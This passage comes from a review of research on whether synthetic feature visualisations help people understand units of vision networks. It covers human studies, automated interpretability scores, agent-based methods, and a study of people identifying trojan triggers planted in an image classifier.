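The other baseline is natural exemplars, which are usually easier to find than synthetic images are to make. If a synthetic image helps more than no references but less than nine photographs, a researcher who has the photographs has little reason to make it, unless the two work better together. Zimmermann's team tested this by combining five photographs with four synthetic images in one condition. Another condition used photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, which directs attention to the right place without a synthetic image. In this study too,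 synthetic images made without a generator helped people more than no references did, but not more than natural exemplars.

Tests of generated images also need a comparison with images that the same generator made for a different unit. These would have the same style and realism but the wrong content. If people did equally well with them, the benefit could not come from anything the search revealed about the unit. Bardon's team used this kind of control when they asked people whether images made for face neurons looked like faces.

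### The elimination shortcut

The no-reference baseline does not catch every way of solving a task without understanding the unit. A participant who sees images that activate the unit strongly and images that activate it weakly can find the right query image in two ways. They can recognise what the strongly activating images have in common, or they can notice that one query image resembles the weakly activating ones and pick the other.

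*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating photographs show corn. One of the two query images also shows corn, so the participant can correctly choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to.

To find out how much this matters, the team repeated a test from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Those photographs should give almost no information about what the unit responds to, so people who relied on them should have scored about 50%. Instead, 62 participants scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 46 participants scored 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

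The difference between the two networks matters more than the fact that both results are above 50%. In the original study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, which suggested that ResNet-50's units were slightly easier to understand. The ranking reverses after subtracting the new baselines, because people scored 23 points above the baseline on ResNet-50 and 26 or 27 points above it on ViT-B/32.

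The reversal is not very certain. Each baseline could be off by about two points in either direction, and the two gains differ by only three or four points. Subtracting the baselines may also overcorrect, because people without useful strong images probably rely on elimination more than people who have them. Elimination has some value too, since knowing what a unit ignores is part of understanding it. Still, the control shows that scores on this task mix two abilities, in proportions that vary between networks, and that a three-point gap in raw scores means very little.

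### A score for pointing at a feature

Colin's team designed two tasks that people can't solve by ruling out a wrong option. The tasks measure what the team calls localizability (whether people can point to where a feature appears in a new photograph) and semanticity (whether they can say what the feature is).

They compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and studied its features instead of single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

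To make the features comparable across models, the team started from a fixed set of 559 photographs. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. This gave 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. An earlier pilot had suggested that testing many features once gives a more stable average than testing a few repeatedly.

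In the pointing task, each participant saw an explanation of the feature and clicked on a new photograph. The team scored the click against a heatmap of the feature's activation, made by a method called RISE, which hides random parts of a photograph many times and records how the activation changes. Raw heatmap values would not be comparable, because some features are active in one small spot and others across most of the picture. The score therefore uses ranks. Let $p$ be the fraction of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and $p_\mu$ the same fraction for the heatmap's average value. Then

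$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \, \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \, \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on the strongest point scores 1, and a click on a point of average strength scores 0.5. Suppose the average lies at the 70th percentile, so that $p_\mu = 0.70$, which can happen when a small region is much more active than the rest. A click at the 85th percentile is halfway from the average to the top, and it scores

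$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.85 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.75$$

A click at the 35th percentile, halfway from the bottom to the average, scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, but this is only loosely true. Someone who clicked on random pixels would land below the average 70% of the time in this example, and would score 0.40 over many clicks. If the average lay at the 90th percentile, they would score 0.30. A more realistic guesser would click on the main object, which might work well here because the team chose features that mattered for classifying that photograph. The study reports no condition in which people clicked without seeing an explanation, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped, and it is hard to say how much of a score of 0.80 reflects understanding of the feature.

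### Scoring what people write

In the description task, participants saw the same kind of explanation, wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team measured the descriptions' agreement and plausibility. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of a feature are, measured with a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Plausibility is how well a description matches the nine photographs that activate the feature most, measured with CLIP's text-image similarity.

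To calculate plausibility, the team cropped each photograph to a small square around the point where the feature was most active. More specific descriptions score higher on these crops. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" matched the full photographs equally well (0.312), but on the crops the longer description scored 0.29 and the shorter one 0.261. Scores in the study ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature's images averaged 0.19.

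Neither measure can establish that a description is correct. Ten people may agree on "dog" when the feature is a kind of fur. Plausibility depends on the top photographs alone, so it shares the weakness that Oikarinen's team identified. It also depends on CLIP as the judge, although CLIP judged all six models and several other judges gave similar results.

### What Colin and colleagues found

The team recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks on attention and completion time. The table gives the typical score for each model.

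| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
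| SigLIP | Images and captions | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures of understanding. The gap in localizability is large for DINOv2 and SigLIP, but for DINOv3 and CLIP it depends a lot on how the heatmaps are made. When the team scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 0.064 to 0.014, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The supervised models still did better on the descriptions, so the heatmaps are not the only evidence for the general finding.

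People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet these had the lowest localizability and agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. The differences in average confidence are small, and confidence was only weakly related to either measure of the descriptions. This is a reason to be wary of studies that only ask people how clear an image seems, since pictures can leave viewers confident in a wrong impression.

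Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher on all three measures. Such features are naturally easier to point to, but their descriptions were also more plausible. The 2023 study, by contrast, found no meaningful relation between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did on the two-choice task. The two results may not conflict, because one compares whole models and the other compares single units. Colin's team also found no significant correlation between the three measures and how well the models classify or segment images. With only six models, though, even a correlation of −0.77 between segmentation and plausibility was not significant, so the team could easily have missed a real relationship.

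A more basic limitation is that the study did not test the synthetic images separately. Each explanation showed a MACO image together with nine natural exemplars and their heatmaps. The photographs and heatmaps might have been enough on their own, and the instructions warned people that the computer-generated image could look bizarre. The contribution of the MACO image is therefore unknown. Leaving it out for half of the participants would be a simple way to measure what it adds. MACO also does not use a generator, so the study does not directly test images made by generative models.

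### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Testing people is slow and expensive. The 2023 study cost at least $12,000 and covered 767 units from nine models, a tiny fraction of the units in those models. It also publicly released more than 130,000 human responses, which researchers can use to check automatic substitutes for human testing.

The best-tested substitute is the Machine Interpretability Score, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). It uses the two-choice task but replaces the participant with DreamSim, a network trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the right and wrong query images, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The predicted chance of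 a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha \big( [\,s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^-, E^+)\,] + [\,s(q^-, E^-) - s(q^+, E^-)\,] \big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to the human results for 5% of the units. The score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of query images.

The score closely tracks human accuracy when the references are photographs, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. Each unit's human score is noisy because it comes from only about 30 answers, so no method could be expected to exceed a correlation of about 0.82 across units. To test the score's predictions, the team picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, none of which people had seen before, and tested 236 participants on them. People did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring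 ones, and the correlation was 0.85.

There is much less evidence that the score matches human results for synthetic images. For feature visualisations, the team compared the two only across models, and found a correlation of 0.95. But high correlations across models are easy to achieve. When the team replaced DreamSim with an older similarity measure, the correlation for photographs was still 0.98 across models but only about 0.5 across units. It is therefore unclear whether the score identifies which synthetic images are useful, and nobody seems to have checked it on images from a generator. Realism could distort the score for those images if DreamSim judges a realistic picture to be closer to every photograph.

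The elimination shortcut also affects the formula. The bracket with $E^+$ is large when the right query resembles the strongly activating images, which is what the task should measure. The bracket with $E^-$ is large when the wrong query resembles the weakly activating images, as in the corn example, and this bracket alone can raise a unit's score well above 0.5. Automatic scores for features of language models may have similar problems. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines public evaluation data and warns that shortcuts in it could inflate the scores.

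A high score also does not mean that a unit does anything useful. Zimmermann's team found that a network scored above chance before training, apparently because many of its units responded to simple differences in colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. The team suggest that simple features, which are easy to recognise, give way to more complex ones that help the network more.

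### Agents that test their own explanations

Some systems imitate the researcher rather than a participant. One is MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues presented in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). MAIA is a vision-language model that can write short programs to run experiments on a unit. It can retrieve the unit's natural exemplars, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing images and read the activations. If the exemplars for a unit all show people in suits, MAIA can generate a suit on a hanger and a person in a T-shirt to see which one activates the unit. It then writes a description of the unit. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA, with 25 rounds of experiments to label each feature.

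In this approach the generated image tests an idea about the unit, whereas a feature visualisation is meant to suggest one. Fooling images are much less likely than with methods that search a generator, because nobody optimises the image to activate the unit. However, the agent can test only the ideas it generates.

MAIA's 2025 successor, SAIA, adds a check at the end. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, designed it to find out what a classifier's output for a given object depends on, so it studies outputs and not hidden neurons. The check works as follows:

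1. SAIA states a conclusion, for example that a classifier responds more to teddy bears in educational settings.
2. A separate language model writes prompts for images that should score high if this is true (teddy bears in classrooms) and images that should score low (teddy bears elsewhere).
3. An image generator produces the pictures and the classifier scores them.
4. If the two groups do not differ enough, SAIA looks at which pictures went against the prediction and starts a new round of experiments.

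In the teddy bear case, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its explanation. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

To test SAIA, Li's team built 130 classifiers with known quirks, such as a bird detector that responds less when there is no beach. They measured how often a description correctly predicted whether a new generated image would score high or low, and SAIA's descriptions did better than those of a MAIA-style agent. The comparison favours SAIA somewhat, because SAIA checks its own descriptions with almost the same measure. But SAIA still did better when the team ran ten MAIA-style agents and kept the description that predicted best. When a language model judged which description was closer to the known quirk, it preferred SAIA's only about 60% of the time for the strongest quirks.

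The agents often miss attributes when a classifier depends on more than one. In five classifiers that required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both attributes in four and the MAIA-style agent in none. In five others where either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one. SAIA tends to stop once it has found an explanation that works, much as activation maximisation tends to find one kind of image and miss the others.

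*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that keeps only the loop between words and pictures. A small language model receives a list of words with their scores so far and suggests a new word. Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the word's score. For one neuron, the list started with "pool table", and within ten rounds the loop had found "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more.

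LINE's results also show the risk of relying on generated test images. The *CoSy* benchmark (2024) generates pictures from a description and checks whether they activate the neuron more than control images do. For neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, pictures generated from LINE's descriptions activated the neuron more than a control image about 97% of the time. Zaigrajew's team also measured how well each description predicted the neuron's activation across photographs, using an automatic model to judge which photographs matched, and found an average correlation of only about 0.08. Low correlations are expected when a concept is rare and the judge is noisy, and the other methods did worse on this network. But on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes, LINE clearly beat a method that captions the most activating photographs when tested on generated pictures, yet did worse than that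 method on photographs, with a correlation of 0.036 against 0.057.

Oikarinen and colleagues used their correlation measure to compare methods of describing neurons in two vision models. A method called Linear Explanations scored highest, ahead of MAIA and other systems based on language models. It generates no images and describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts "dog" and two parts "cat", so it can record how strongly the neuron responds to each of several things.

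## Do synthetic images help people predict a unit's responses?

The evidence comes from the two-choice task, in which people compare two photographs, and the occlusion task, in which they compare two partly covered copies of one photograph. The synthetic images came from methods that do not use a generator, mostly Olah's and sometimes MACO, so the results apply directly only to such images. How far they also apply to images from a GAN or a diffusion model depends on why people did well or badly, and some of the experiments offer clues to the reasons.

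### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran their first experiment in a laboratory with ten people familiar with convolutional networks. It covered 45 channels from different layers of GoogLeNet. Everyone did the task under three conditions: with nine strongly and nine weakly activating synthetic images, with the same numbers of photographs, and with no reference images. The query images were always photographs.

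People were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and close to 50% of the time without references. Some researchers had doubted that feature visualisations reflect what a network does, but this result shows that Olah's images contain information about many channels. People were right 92% of the time with photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline and had not expected to work better. When people answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and they much more often said they were very confident.

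The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of whom had no expertise, and used 80 channels. It varied the number of reference images and whether people saw weakly activating ones. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in all four arrangements. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the main comparison online with 260 crowdworkers, half of whom saw synthetic images and half photographs. They chose that number to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original.

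| Experiment | People | Reference images | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first | 10 | Nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Laboratory, second | 23 | Nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Laboratory, second | 23 | One strong | 65% | 73% |
| Online repeat | 260 | Nine strong and nine weak | 65% | 84% |

The ranking is the same in every row, but accuracy with synthetic images ranged from 65% to 82% even with the same arrangement of references, so no single figure describes how much Olah's images help. The experiments used different people and partly different channels, and it is hard to tell which difference mattered more.

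Extra reference images helped people more when they were photographs. Going from one strong reference to nine strong and nine weak ones raised accuracy by 18 points for photographs and by about 7 for synthetic images. This may be because nine photographs show a feature in nine different settings, so viewers can look for what they share. Nine synthetic images of one channel may repeat one another, even though the search included a term that rewards variety.

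Borowski's team expected experts to do better than lay people, but found no significant difference. Dividing the experts by how well they knew feature visualisations didn't show a consistent pattern either, though some groups contained only one person. Lack of familiarity with the images doesn't seem to limit people's performance.

Another concern was that researchers publish their clearest visualisations, which may give too good an impression of the rest. Olah's team or Borowski's team had hand-picked nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment because their images seemed easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen channels, but the difference was significant only in an analysis that combined synthetic images and photographs. Nine channels are too few to measure a small effect, so hand-picking may matter a little. Photographs were more helpful than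 synthetic images even for the hand-picked channels.

Accuracy also varied widely between channels. For the channel that was hardest with synthetic images, four of the ten participants answered correctly, compared with nine when they saw photographs. For another channel, the numbers were reversed. Each figure is based on ten answers, so some of this variation is noise, but synthetic images may well be the better guide to some channels. Borowski and colleagues thought the hard cases tended to have reference images that differed a lot from one another, or features that did not match any familiar concept, while the easy ones showed clear shapes or parts of objects.

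The participants also rated, from −100 to 100, how well synthetic images for three channels seemed to explain photographs that activated those channels. Ratings varied widely and averaged near the middle of the scale, although the team had chosen the channels for their clear images. Doing the experiment significantly improved the ratings for only one of the three channels. Some people said the synthetic images were exhausting to make sense of, and four said their first impression of an image was more reliable than further thought.

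### Do synthetic images show what causes a response?

Supporters of synthetic images could reply that the images' main purpose is to separate the cause of a unit's response from things that merely appear alongside it in photographs, not to help people predict which photograph the unit prefers. Someone who has seen a synthetic image should then be able to predict how covering part of a photograph would change the unit's response.

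Zimmermann's team designed the occlusion task to test this claim. They recruited 323 crowdworkers and analysed the answers of 250 who passed checks on attention and effort, with 50 people in each of five groups. Four groups saw nine reference images each: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The fifth group saw no references. The experiment covered 18 channels of GoogLeNet, with ten different photographs for each.

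People were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66–67% with the other three kinds of reference, and 60% with no reference. All four groups with references did significantly better than the group without, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The synthetic images therefore helped a little, but there was no sign that they gave people a better idea than photographs did of what caused the unit's response.

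Even the small benefit looks less impressive compared with simply choosing the copy that hides less of the main object, a strategy that uses no information about the unit. Three researchers who each judged the photographs this way averaged about 63% correct. Their majority vote was correct on 70%, which is higher than the average for people who had seen any of the reference images. The researchers had to guess on about a third of the photographs, however, because the main object was unclear.

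The participants may have used similar strategies. Of the simple strategies the team compared with people's individual choices, the closest match used a model of where people look in a picture to pick the copy in which the square covers the less eye-catching region. The agreement was only moderate, and people with references took longer to answer than people without, so they probably did study the images. People who had seen synthetic images agreed with one another less than people who had seen photographs, which suggests that they drew different conclusions from the same pictures.

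This is good evidence against a large advantage for synthetic images, but the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of five points, because the averages are uncertain by three to five points in either direction. The squares were also large, at 40% of the photograph's width and height, which could have hidden any advantage in finer detail.

The blurred photographs showed people which region of each reference mattered, yet they were no more useful than ordinary photographs. Participants also had to find the same feature in a new photograph and judge which square hid more of it, which may have been harder than knowing where to look in the references. People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit, so some errors probably came from pairs whose effects were nearly equal.

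Accuracy also depended much more on the channel than on the kind of reference. People did well on a channel that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, which was easy to see in both the references and the query images. On many other channels they did little better than guessing, whichever kind of reference they had seen.

### Would better synthetic images help more?

Olah's method dates from 2017, and later methods might help people more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of one of these, MACO, with the occlusion task. The test covered ResNet-50, the older convolutional network VGG16, and a vision transformer. One group saw Olah's images, another saw none, a third saw plain MACO images, and a fourth saw MACO images with a transparency mask that fades out the less important regions.

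Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group that saw Olah's images. How researchers make an image can therefore affect how much people learn from it, and poor results with one method do not show that all synthetic images are equally unhelpful. For images made by generative models, this suggests that a stronger image prior can help the viewer as well as improve the picture.

However, no group in the test saw photographs, so it cannot show whether MACO closes the gap with natural exemplars. The units were also class outputs, which may have made the task easier. If a MACO image clearly shows a fish, a participant can guess that the unit stands for a kind of fish and choose the copy in which the fish is more visible. Most hidden units have no class name to guess, so recognising an object may help less with them.

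The vision transformer was the hardest network overall. Fel and colleagues report a log-odds difference of 0.49 between it and ResNet-50, so the odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet-50. For example, if people were right 60% of the time on the transformer, they would be right about 71% of the time on ResNet-50. The odds for VGG16 were about 1.4 times those for the transformer. These odds don't measure how much the images helped on each network, and some networks may have had easier photographs.

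### Nine networks

Borowski's result could have been specific to GoogLeNet. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* extended the two-choice task to nine networks, including deeper and wider convolutional networks, vision transformers, and networks trained with CLIP's method on 400 million captioned images. The researchers picked 84 random units from each network, and 30 people answered for each unit.

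For every network, natural exemplars helped people more than synthetic images did, and people who saw natural exemplars were right around 80% of the time. The newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. With synthetic images, people tended to be less accurate on networks that classified images better.

People may have done worse on newer networks partly because they saw worse images. Researchers had refined Olah's method on GoogLeNet, and its settings may not suit other designs. Fel's team had found that it produces poor images for a vision transformer. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tried to make the comparison fair by automatically adjusting how long the search runs and how strongly it rewards variety. The images for different networks then activated their units to a comparable degree. But they could not redesign the whole method for each network, and they decided against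 a procedure made for vision transformers because one of its steps seemed hard to justify.

One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, tiny alterations to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The search has fewer ways to exploit such a network with meaningless patterns, so its synthetic images should be cleaner. People did significantly better with them than with synthetic images for the ordinary ResNet-50, and only GoogLeNet gave comparable results among the nine networks. Changing the classifier thus removed some of the problem with synthetic images, as changing the image prior did in the MACO test, but photographs were still far more helpful.

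Within a network, the units that people understood well from photographs were often not the ones they understood well from synthetic images. Scores for the two kinds of image were moderately related in a few networks, but there was no general pattern. This fits Borowski's finding that some channels are easy with one kind of reference and hard with the other. A researcher who has only one kind of image may therefore wrongly conclude that a unit can't be interpreted.

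### Do photographs win because the test uses photographs?

In the two-choice task, photographs may have an unfair advantage because the query images are photographs too. A participant can compare the colours, settings and animals directly, without working out what the unit responds to.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that natural query images are the right test because people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images. They also point out that supporters of synthetic images had presented the images' unnatural look as a strength, because it supposedly lets them show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, this precision should also have helped people predict responses to photographs.

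Photographs are the better starting point for predicting a unit's response to other photographs. This does not settle which images give a better understanding of the unit, because people can do well on the task by matching similar pictures. The Machine Interpretability Score closely predicts human accuracy from similarity alone, so the task does not require more than matching.

The occlusion task partly tests whether resemblance explains the photographs' advantage. Its two query images are copies of the same photograph, so a general resemblance to the references does not favour either one. Photographs lost their advantage in this task, as one would expect if resemblance explained much of their lead in the other task. Zimmermann's team also found that the query photograph rarely belonged to the same ImageNet class as the reference photographs, so people could not have done well just by matching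 classes.

Alternatively, a real difference between the kinds of reference image may have been too small to detect in the occlusion task, because all of them helped so little. Repeating the two-choice task with synthetic images that look like photographs could distinguish between the two explanations. If resemblance explains the gap, those images should reduce it.

Synthetic images also activate channels more strongly than photographs do, typically about ten times as strongly in Borowski's first experiment. The team tried to match the two by stopping the search as soon as the activation reached that of the photographs. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything, so they would probably have helped people even less.

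### Does the test make units look easier to understand than they are?

Most of these experiments used query images from the very ends of each unit's activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the task harder in tests of two networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained on captioned images. They kept the same reference images but used slightly less extreme strong and weak query images, starting at the 99th percentile. An image at that percentile still activates the unit strongly, since only 500 of 50,000 photographs would activate it more.

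That small change reduced accuracy with synthetic images almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, and it fell further when the queries came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers did not test synthetic images at those levels because accuracy was already so close to chance. The units that people found easiest in the original task did not necessarily stay easy.

The harder task may be unfair if a unit responds to unrelated things. If a unit responds most strongly to dogs and slightly less strongly to car wheels, the references would show only dogs, and participants could not tell from them that the wheel was the right answer. The researchers argued that such a unit should have separate peaks in its distribution of activations, but they found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, because responses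 to dogs and wheels could overlap enough to form one smooth curve. Even if the task is unfair in this way, someone who wants to predict the unit's behaviour needs to know that it also responds to wheels.

The result agrees with the proofs by Geirhos's team that extreme images guarantee little about a unit's other responses. It is also a more serious problem for synthetic images than the gap with photographs. On these two networks, people could use synthetic images to pick out the most extreme photographs, but hardly to predict anything less extreme. The original scores may also be inflated, since Colin and colleagues found that people can sometimes succeed by eliminating the wrong answer.

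### Are neurons the wrong thing to visualise?

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. No single image could explain such a neuron well, so people's poor predictions would be due more to the choice of unit than to the quality of the image.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find combinations of neurons easier to understand. They started from 80 neurons in ResNet-50. For each one, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activations of the whole layer in a table $A$, with one row per photograph and one column per neuron. They then looked for two smaller tables whose product is close to $A$:

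$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0, \; D \ge 0$$

Each of the ten columns of $D$ is a direction, which gives a weight to every neuron in the layer. $Z$ records how strongly each photograph activates each direction. The team kept the direction that was most often the strongest on the 300 photographs. For example, if a neuron responds to both cats and cars, one direction might combine it with neurons that respond only to cats. A sparse autoencoder has a similar purpose, but the team thought this simpler method was more stable and better suited to activations that are never negative.

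Separate groups of people did the two-choice task for neurons and for directions. The first two experiments used only photographs, so they give no direct evidence about synthetic images. In the second, the team chose weakly activating photographs from the same classes as the strongly activating ones, or closely related classes, so that people could not rely on broad categories. The third experiment was based on the second, but MACO images replaced four of the nine photographs on each side.

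| Reference images on each side | People analysed | Accuracy for neurons | Accuracy for directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine photographs | 138 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Nine photographs, with similar classes on both sides | 133 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Five photographs and four MACO images | 122 | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Directions were easier than neurons in all three experiments, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. The network also seemed to rely on directions more, since hiding the feature in a photograph usually lowered the classifier's score more for a direction than for a neuron, except in the earliest group of layers. These results at least partly support the objection, because many units in the earlier studies may have been poor choices for any kind of explanation.

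But choosing better units did not make the synthetic images more useful than photographs. Accuracy was significantly lower in the third experiment than in the second, and it fell for both neurons and directions. The worst results were for neurons in the deepest layers, where accuracy was 80.2% in the first experiment and 68.3% in the third. Colin's team suggest that people may find it tiring to combine two such different kinds of image.

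People who saw MACO images also saw four fewer photographs on each side, so they may have done worse because they lacked those photographs rather than because the synthetic images confused them. Either way, the MACO images seem to have helped less than the photographs they replaced. The mixed condition in the occlusion study had the same weakness. To test whether synthetic images add anything to photographs, researchers would need to show them alongside all nine photographs.

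The 2026 revision of Colin and colleagues' paper reports a different third experiment, which tests VGG16. Directions were again easier to understand than neurons. ResNet-50 was easier to understand than VGG16, but only when the team compared directions. ResNet-50's features seem to be spread over more neurons, which makes the network seem harder to understand when people judge neurons one at a time. The same problem could affect the comparison of nine networks, so the finding that newer networks are no easier to understand may not hold for directions.

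### Would pictures from a generator do better?

Borowski and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for other kinds of feature visualisation, but there is reason to expect a generator to help. If photographs did better in the two-choice task because they resemble the query images, generated images should share some of that advantage. Generated images also have realistic colours and lighting and usually show whole objects, so people would probably find them less tiring than Olah's images. The MACO test gives some evidence that resembling photographs helps, because people did better with MACO's images, which are closer to photographs in their balance of coarse and fine detail.

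However, a realistic picture helps only if it resembles the photographs that activate the unit. For one site in a monkey's brain, BigGAN generated a bird whose curved neck seemed to matter more than the rest of the bird. Suppose a unit in a classifier responded the same way, and a person had to choose between a photograph of a curved stair rail and one of a bird with its neck tucked in. After seeing the generated bird, they might confidently choose the bird, which would be wrong. An Olah-style image full of curves would look stranger but could lead them to choose the rail.

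Generated pictures may also be less varied than natural exemplars. DGN-AM tends to produce similar pictures, so nine of its images could be little more useful than one. Plug and Play Generative Networks and some diffusion methods might do better because their pictures are more varied. The occlusion task leaves less room for improvement, since even photographs with the important patch marked raised accuracy by only six or seven points.

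None of this would solve the problem with less extreme query images, because a search through a generator still looks for images that activate the unit strongly. People need other examples to learn how the unit responds to the rest. Researchers could show them images from an XDream search that activate the unit less strongly, along with the ones that activate it most.

Testing generated pictures on people would be fairly simple. Each participant in the occlusion study saw only one kind of reference image, and Zimmermann's team released their code and data. Other researchers could therefore collect answers only for generated pictures and compare them with the existing results. They would also need a control group that saw pictures generated for a different unit, but no other new conditions.

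## Do generator-made images help people find planted flaws?

None of the prediction experiments showed people images from a generator, but some experiments with planted flaws did. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether synthetic images helped people identify the triggers of trojans planted in a classifier. Some of the images came from a generator and some did not, so this is the most direct evidence on whether generators help.

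Because the researchers planted the trojans themselves, they could mark each answer right or wrong. The task also suits synthetic images, since a search might construct a trigger that isn't in any of the available photographs.

### Twelve triggers

Casper's team planted 12 trojans in one ResNet-50 classifier. Each makes the network give a particular wrong label when its trigger is present. The team picked the labels at random, so nobody could guess a trigger from its label. There were four triggers of each type:

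- A patch trigger is a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley emoji, for example, produces the label "bullfrog".
- A style trigger is a texture that covers the whole image. Elephant skin produces "ice cream".
- A natural trigger is an object that is already in the photograph. A fork produces "cicada".

Half of the patch and style triggers work only on pictures of one class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan. The patch and style triggers produced the wrong label 82–100% of the time, and the natural ones 31–43%. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 points.

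### Nine kinds of image

Every method in the study started from the wrong label and searched for something that makes the network produce it. Four of the nine methods were feature visualisations made without a trained generator. Two of these used Olah's wave patterns (a Fourier representation), and the other two used a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The search adjusts the CPPN's weights from scratch for each image, so the CPPN learns nothing from photographs. For each representation, one method visualised the class output and the other visualised the ten neurons in the layer before it that did most to raise that output.

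Two more methods, also without a generator, were meant to reconstruct the trigger. One makes an adversarial patch, adjusting the pixels of a small picture until it causes the wrong label when pasted into many photographs. The other, TABOR, penalises large or complicated triggers, and its designers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels.

Two methods draw the patch with an image generator. The first alters the generator's latents, the internal numbers from which it draws a picture, and produces one patch at a time. The second fine-tunes the generator's weights, and the generator can then produce any number of patches. As with the adversarial patch, the goal is to cause the wrong label in many photographs.

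The ninth method, SNAFUE, makes patches by altering a generator's latents, then searches about 265,000 small natural images for ones that activate the network similarly. People see only the natural images it finds, not the generated patches.

The team recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at ten images per method and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options had similar colours or meanings to the right one. With 100 people in a group, the standard error of a group's score on each trigger is at most 5 percentage points.

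### Which images helped

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the triggers of each type.

| Images | Trained generator? | Patch | Style | Natural | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered generator latents | Yes | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Fine-tuned generator | Yes | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | Only to guide the search | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| CPPN, class output | No | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
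| Adversarial patch | No | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | No | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | No | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, class output | No | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | No | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
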